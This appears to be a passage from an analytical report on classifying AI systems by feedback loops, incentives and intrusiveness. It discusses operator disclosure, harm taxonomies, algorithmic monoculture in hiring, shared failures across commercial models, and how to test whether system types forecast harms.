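Suppose two people read a web page about hiring software that "learns what makes a great employee". One assumes the seller retrains the model every month on the people its customers hire, and records an ML model loop. The other assumes the seller trained the model once, and records no loop. Both may understand the definition. Teaching them for longer or writing a clearer definition wouldn't help, because they need to know how often the seller retrains the model, if at all.

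Raters have the same difficulty with incentives. The seller might charge a fixed fee or a fee for each person hired, and this may be stated only in a contract. With a fee per hire, the seller earns money even when the customer hires someone unsuitable. For a feed, raters would need to know which metric engineers use to choose between versions, and companies seldom publish this in detail.

Raters who lack these facts might still agree, because they make the same assumption. For example, they might all assume that an advertising-funded product maximises viewing time, and get a high kappa even if it doesn't. Raters therefore need to be able to answer "can't tell". *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) shows what can happen without that option. Experts found too little information to assign a risk class to 14 of 138 uses of AI, but a language model had labelled all 14 low risk.

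Raters also need to agree on what they are rating. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and technical documents, and found no clear, consistent definitions of "AI model" or "AI system". If one person rates the hiring model alone and another rates the model together with the recruiter who uses it, they may disagree about autonomy even with the same facts.

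### What operators would need to disclose

A short list of facts would answer many of the questions that outsiders now have to guess at:

| What the operator discloses | What raters could then judge |
|---|---|
| When it retrains the model, and on which data | Whether the system's output becomes training data |
| Whether it learns what happened to people it rejected | Whether its decisions limit what the model can learn |
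| Which inputs its own decisions can change | Whether there is a feature loop |
| The numbers it uses to choose between versions | Which proxy it optimises |
| How it and its suppliers are paid | Who gains when that number rises |
| Results of experiments that changed the output | How far the system steers people |

Some existing schemes cover part of this. The OECD framework includes a model's objectives and performance measures, and a Reward Report would also record changes over time. A dated record matters because two people could classify a system differently just by looking at it in different years.

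People can rate such documents fairly consistently. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers rated what AI developers and others had reported about social impacts. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.75 for reports released with a model and 0.83 for later ones. But even an accurate rating of a report can mislead if the report is wrong, so someone independent would have to check the operator's answers against logs and contracts. An auditor could do this in confidence if the operator didn't want to publish its metrics.

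Disclosure wouldn't settle every disagreement, because even a bank's own records can't separate an individual loop from a feature loop.

Researchers could test how much disclosure helps by giving one group of raters the public descriptions of 50 systems and another group the same descriptions plus the facts in the table. If raters in the second group agreed with each other much more often, missing information would be the main problem. If both groups disagreed equally often, the definitions of the types would probably need more work.

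## What do types show that totals and averages hide?

An *aggregate account* makes one judgement about "AI" or "algorithms" as a whole, or collects the harms of very different systems in one list. Lists like this are useful to people who build or assess systems, because few of them know what has already gone wrong in other fields. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and grouped the harms they describe under five themes:

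| Theme | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system reinforces unjust beliefs about a social group | An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns mostly Black women |
| Allocative | People lose opportunities or money | Advertisers hide housing advertisements from some racial groups |
| Quality of service | A product works worse for some groups | Speech recognition has a word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers |
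| Interpersonal | A system harms relationships, health, privacy or people's sense of control | A man uses a car's app to follow his former partner |
| Social system | Institutions, public knowledge or the environment suffer | Bots spread political propaganda |

The list's main benefit is a shared vocabulary. Researchers had used different names for similar harms, and an engineer needs more detail than someone writing a general policy. The list is much less useful as a score, and Shelby and colleagues warn against using it only to measure how harmful a system is overall. They cite the study of the hospital screening tool under both allocative harm and damage to health, so someone who counted headings would count one badly chosen label twice.

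*The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) connects harms to their technical sources. *First-order risks* come from how people design, build and use a system, such as unsuitable training data or the lack of a quick way to switch it off. *Second-order risks*, such as injury or discrimination, arise when first-order risks interact with the real world. For example, a self-driving car trained only in Sweden has no kangaroos in its training data (a first-order risk), so it may crash in Australia (a second-order risk). An assessor can work backwards from a feared harm to its possible sources, and can drop the harm from the list if the system has none of them.

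This scheme is weaker on feedback. It has a category for new behaviour in models that keep learning after launch, but it treats models that engineers continually retrain as if their data were static. A credit model that a bank retrained every month on its own borrowers would fall outside the category, although it would have an ML model loop. Tan and colleagues also expect that fixing first-order risks will naturally reduce second-order ones. Fixing the hospital's label would do so, but a pricing tool that overcharges keen customers may have no technical fault to fix.

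### One word for many technologies

In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) imagine a world where the only word for transport is "vehicle". People there argue about whether vehicles are good for the environment without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. When rockets get faster, customers ask their car dealers about the new models. They think the word "AI" causes the same confusion, because ChatGPT has little in common with the software a bank uses to assess loan applicants. They separate generative AI, which produces text or images, from predictive AI, which tries to predict things like who will commit a crime. They are cautiously optimistic about generative AI but think predictive AI often doesn't work at all.

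Kapoor told Princeton Engineering that the technologies behind what we call AI often have nothing to do with each other. This is becoming less true, since a version of Gemini, a generative model, now does the predictive job of picking videos for YouTube. The Gemini chatbot and YouTube's recommender still belong in different classes, because the chatbot answers a question someone has asked, while the recommender chooses what a viewer sees next and learns from the click. So the confusion Narayanan and Kapoor describe would remain even if every product used the same technique.

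### Opposite effects can cancel

Suppose a researcher asks whether retraining makes systems less fair, and measures the gap in error rates between two groups of people in 100 systems. Sixty of the systems receive accurate new data about the people they misjudged, and retraining narrows their gap by 4 percentage points. The other 40 learn only about people they accepted, and retraining widens their gap by 6 points. The average change is:

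$$\frac{60 \times (-4) + 40 \times 6}{100} = 0$$

The researcher would report that retraining makes no difference on average, even though it changes the gap in every system in the study. A regulator who knew the types could stop automatic retraining in the 40 harmful cases and let it continue in the rest, which would lower the average gap by 2.4 points. The average also depends on how many systems of each type the study includes. With 20 systems of the first type and 80 of the second, retraining would raise the average gap by 4 points, although its effect on each type would be the same.

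These numbers are invented, but an average has hidden a similar problem in hiring. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained data on about 4.2 million real job applications to 156 employers. All the employers used models from pymetrics, which score applicants on how they play online games. American regulators check for discrimination with the "four-fifths rule", under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most selected group's rate. Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes easily.

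Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, as American guidelines require. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 failed. Some positions will fail by chance with so many tests, and a statistical correction for this reduced the number to about 82, or 10.6%. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to these positions. Grouping the positions by occupation hid most of the problem again.

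This is good evidence for breaking down averages, but not for breaking them down by feedback, incentives and intrusiveness in particular. Every position used the same vendor, the same kind of model and nearly the same games, so all of them would probably have fallen into one class on those three axes. The correction also shows a drawback of dividing systems finely, because smaller groups produce more false alarms.

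### One harm with several causes

Narayanan and Kapoor describe three cases in which a prediction affects someone's money or medical care, so a list of harms would probably put them close together.

In the first, an American insurer used a prediction that an 85-year-old patient would need care for 17 days. It stopped paying after that, although she was still in severe pain and couldn't push a walker without help. A more accurate prediction would have helped her, if the insurer wanted one. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that such tools may have started as a way to stop nursing homes from keeping patients indefinitely, and later become a way to cut costs. If so, the problem changed from a wrong proxy to a conflict of interest without any change to the model.

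In 2013, the insurance company Allstate proposed new prices in Maryland that would have raised some customers' rates dramatically, but the state refused the proposal. People over 62 were heavily overrepresented among those customers, perhaps because they are less likely to shop around. A more accurate prediction of who would tolerate a price rise would have made things worse for customers.

The third system estimated how long patients would live after a kidney transplant, so that those with the most years ahead could receive kidneys first. Patients whose kidneys failed young would have had an advantage, which gave people with kidney disease a reason to take less care of themselves. It is doubtful that anyone would have done so, but patients and doctors noticed the incentive during consultations, and the planners dropped the idea. The problem was strategic behaviour, so a more accurate model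 would have had the same flaw.

All three are predictive AI, and "make the model more accurate" is the right advice for at most one of them.

### Placing the systems

The table below places nine systems on the three axes. Placements marked E are based on evidence about the real system, such as an experiment, its data or the operator's description, and those marked J are based on judgement.

| System | Feedback | Incentives | Intrusiveness |
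|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail's spam filter | ML model loop through users' corrections (E) | Mostly aligned, except with spammers (J) | Processes private email but hardly interrupts (E) |
| YouTube's recommender | Feature loop through each viewer and ML model loop through everybody (E) | Partly in conflict with viewers (J) | Strong steering (E) |
| X's feed in 2023 | Feature loop through the accounts people follow (E) | In conflict with users mainly on politics (E) | Steers whom people follow (E) |
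| Google Search with AI Overviews | Fewer clicks to learn from (J) | In conflict with publishers (E) | Steers people away from other sites (E) |
| ChatGPT | ML model loop through ratings (E) | Wrong proxy in April 2025 (E) | Collects a lot if memory is on (J) |
| PredPol's policing software | ML model loop (J) | Police and residents may want different patrols (J) | Little personal data, but brings officers to people's streets (J) |
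| Hospital screening tool | Weak or none (E) | Wrong proxy (E) | Sensitive health data, no interruption (J) |
| A lender's credit model | Up to five loops (J) | Partly in conflict with applicants (J) | A lot of financial data (J) |
| Pymetrics' hiring models | ML model loop if new hires become training examples (J) | Partly in conflict with applicants (J) | Up to 16 games, with results reused for 330 days (E) |

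Fourteen of the 27 placements rest on evidence, and some of that evidence is only a company's account of its own product. PredPol has the best-known feedback loop, but it gets a J because researchers have simulated the loop and nobody has tracked it in a real city. The lender's row rests on reasoning alone, without any bank's data. Lending is a convenient example because its steps are easy to describe.

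The table groups systems that other schemes separate. ChatGPT and the hospital tool share no technique or sector, but both went wrong because someone trained a model on the wrong quantity.

### Failures that several systems share

Classifying systems one at a time can miss harms that depend on how their mistakes overlap. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three companies and ten excellent job candidates. Each company wrongly rejects two of the ten. If all three reject the same two, those two get no offers. If each company rejects a different pair, everyone still has at least two chances. Either way, the average error rate is 20% and each company's software would go in the same place in the table above.

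Toups and colleagues call it a *systemic failure* when every available model gets the same case wrong. They record the results in a *failure matrix*, where $F_{ij}$ is 1 if model $j$ is wrong about case $i$ and 0 otherwise. With $N$ cases and three models, they compare the observed rate of systemic failure with the rate they would expect if the models made their mistakes independently:

$$\text{observed} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_{i1}F_{i2}F_{i3} \qquad\qquad \text{expected} = \bar{f}_1\,\bar{f}_2\,\bar{f}_3$$

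Here $\bar{f}_j$ is model $j$'s overall error rate. The data came from an earlier audit of commercial services sold by companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. It covered 11 datasets from 2020 to 2022, with three services tested on each. The services recognised spoken commands, emotions in faces, or whether a piece of text was positive or negative. The expected rates below follow from the published error rates:

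| Dataset | Error rates of the three services | Expected to fail in all three | Observed to fail in all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT (speech) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| RAFDB (faces) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| WAIMAI (text) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

The observed rate was higher than the expected rate in all 11 datasets. Improving single models did little to reduce systemic failures. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's service got a net 303 more WAIMAI texts right. It corrected 78 that all three services had got wrong, but it also made 78 new mistakes on texts that the other two already got wrong, so the number of systemic failures didn't change. Across all the improvements in the study, only 10% of the gains were on cases that both other models had failed, although such cases made up 27% of the possible gains.

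Some cases are harder than others, so models would share some failures even if they had nothing in common. Toups and colleagues found that services failed together more often on faces whose emotions people disagreed about. But the services also failed together on some faces that people found easy. Shared training data or designs could explain those failures, but the researchers couldn't check because the companies keep those details secret.

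They also compared two skin cancer detection models with two dermatologists on 656 images. Both dermatologists made the same mistake even more often than both models did. However, the models' shared mistakes were 8.2% above the expected rate for dark skin and 1.5% below it for light skin, while the dermatologists' shared mistakes didn't vary significantly with skin tone.

Toups and colleagues describe these results as failures of people, but their main data consists of recordings, photographs and texts. Someone whose voice all three services misheard once might have been understood after repeating the command. The pymetrics data is more realistic because it follows the same applicants from job to job. Among those who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation from any of them. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, the figure would have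 been about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, which presumably didn't all screen applicants in the same way.

Shared rejection may not leave more people without work, though. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm. Once the first employer hires its favourite candidate, the next has to choose someone else, even from an identical ranking. This is a good reply about hiring, but it doesn't apply to speech recognition or cancer diagnosis, where a correct result for one person doesn't leave fewer for others.

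A facet for shared suppliers would capture part of the problem by recording who built each model and how many alternatives come from the same source. It would have identified the 42 pymetrics models that served more than one employer. It would have missed the shared failures that Toups and colleagues studied, because those services came from competing companies and still failed on the same cases.

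### Can anyone predict what an adaptive system will do?

A more basic objection is that knowing a system's type may not tell us what it will do. Matias and Wright (2022) argue in *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* that nobody can yet reliably predict the effects of algorithms that adapt to people while people adapt to them. In 2012, for example, Instagram restricted searches for posts that promoted self-harm and eating disorders, after advocacy groups asked for action. The people behind those posts changed how they posted and became more popular.

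Matias and Wright list six common patterns. Algorithms can reinforce one person's habits, herd people towards what is already popular, suppress a group's views or opportunities, cluster similar people together, divide society into hostile camps, or optimise for one party at another's expense. These labels describe what happened without settling whether it was good, so they are not enough to decide which cases to stop. Herding helped Black Lives Matter activists reach a national audience, but it also spread stolen intimate photographs of the actor Jennifer Lawrence across Reddit.

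Matias and Wright suggest testing algorithms on simulated users before launch and running small field experiments with public consent. Researchers have since run large experiments on feeds, but these measured the effects of existing systems, which is easier than predicting the effects of a new one. Their argument can also be used to excuse operators. Matias and Wright report that Nick Clegg, then at Facebook, argued that the company bore less responsibility for its algorithms because the people using them were unpredictable. But an operator that can't predict what its system will do could equally be expected to test it on fewer people first.

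### Has a system's class ever forecast its harms?

No published study seems to have classified systems at launch by their feedback, incentives and intrusiveness and then checked which ones caused harm, though a few have come close.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI later caused. They compared 1,901 incidents with the companies' American securities filings from before and after each one, using 24 types of risk. In half of the cases, the company hadn't mentioned that type of risk in either filing. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. The study classifies harms rather than systems, and it doesn't show that companies failed to foresee the harms they left out, since the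 law requires them to disclose only what would matter to an investor.

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes software that compares a new product with 2,034 past incidents on features such as its technology, users and field, and shows the most relevant ones. The original eight features don't include feedback loops or incentives. A language model rated the software's suggestions higher than those of a simpler method in 86.2% of comparisons, and the result held up on products launched later. But the score measures only whether an incident looked relevant, and nobody checked whether the products went on to cause similar harm.

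A proper test could follow 300 new systems. Before launch, raters would place each one on the three axes, using the kind of facts operators would need to disclose, while other raters would record only its sector and technique. Both groups would then write down the probability of specific harms within two years, such as a widening gap in error rates or more users saying they regret the time they spent on the system. People who didn't know the classifications would measure the outcomes.

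The researchers would have to include systems that never make the news, because incident databases contain only those that went wrong. They would also need to measure how much the systems are used. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) makes this point about conversational AI, where estimated harm has risen but use has risen faster. If incidents double from 100 to 200 while conversations grow from 10 million to 40 million, the rate falls from ten incidents per million conversations to five.

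The forecasts could then be scored by their average squared error. Suppose 30 of the 300 systems cause a particular harm. Someone who knew only this overall rate would give every system a 10% chance and score 0.090. If 24 of the 30 belong to one class of 75 systems, forecasting 32% for that class and 2.7% for the rest would lower the score to 0.074. The types would be worth collecting only if forecasts based on them scored better than forecasts based on sector and technique, which are much easier to find out.

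The researchers would also have to keep the forecasts sealed, since an operator who read one might fix the system and so make the forecast wrong. If the predicted harm were serious enough, they would have to warn the operator anyway and leave that system out of the score.
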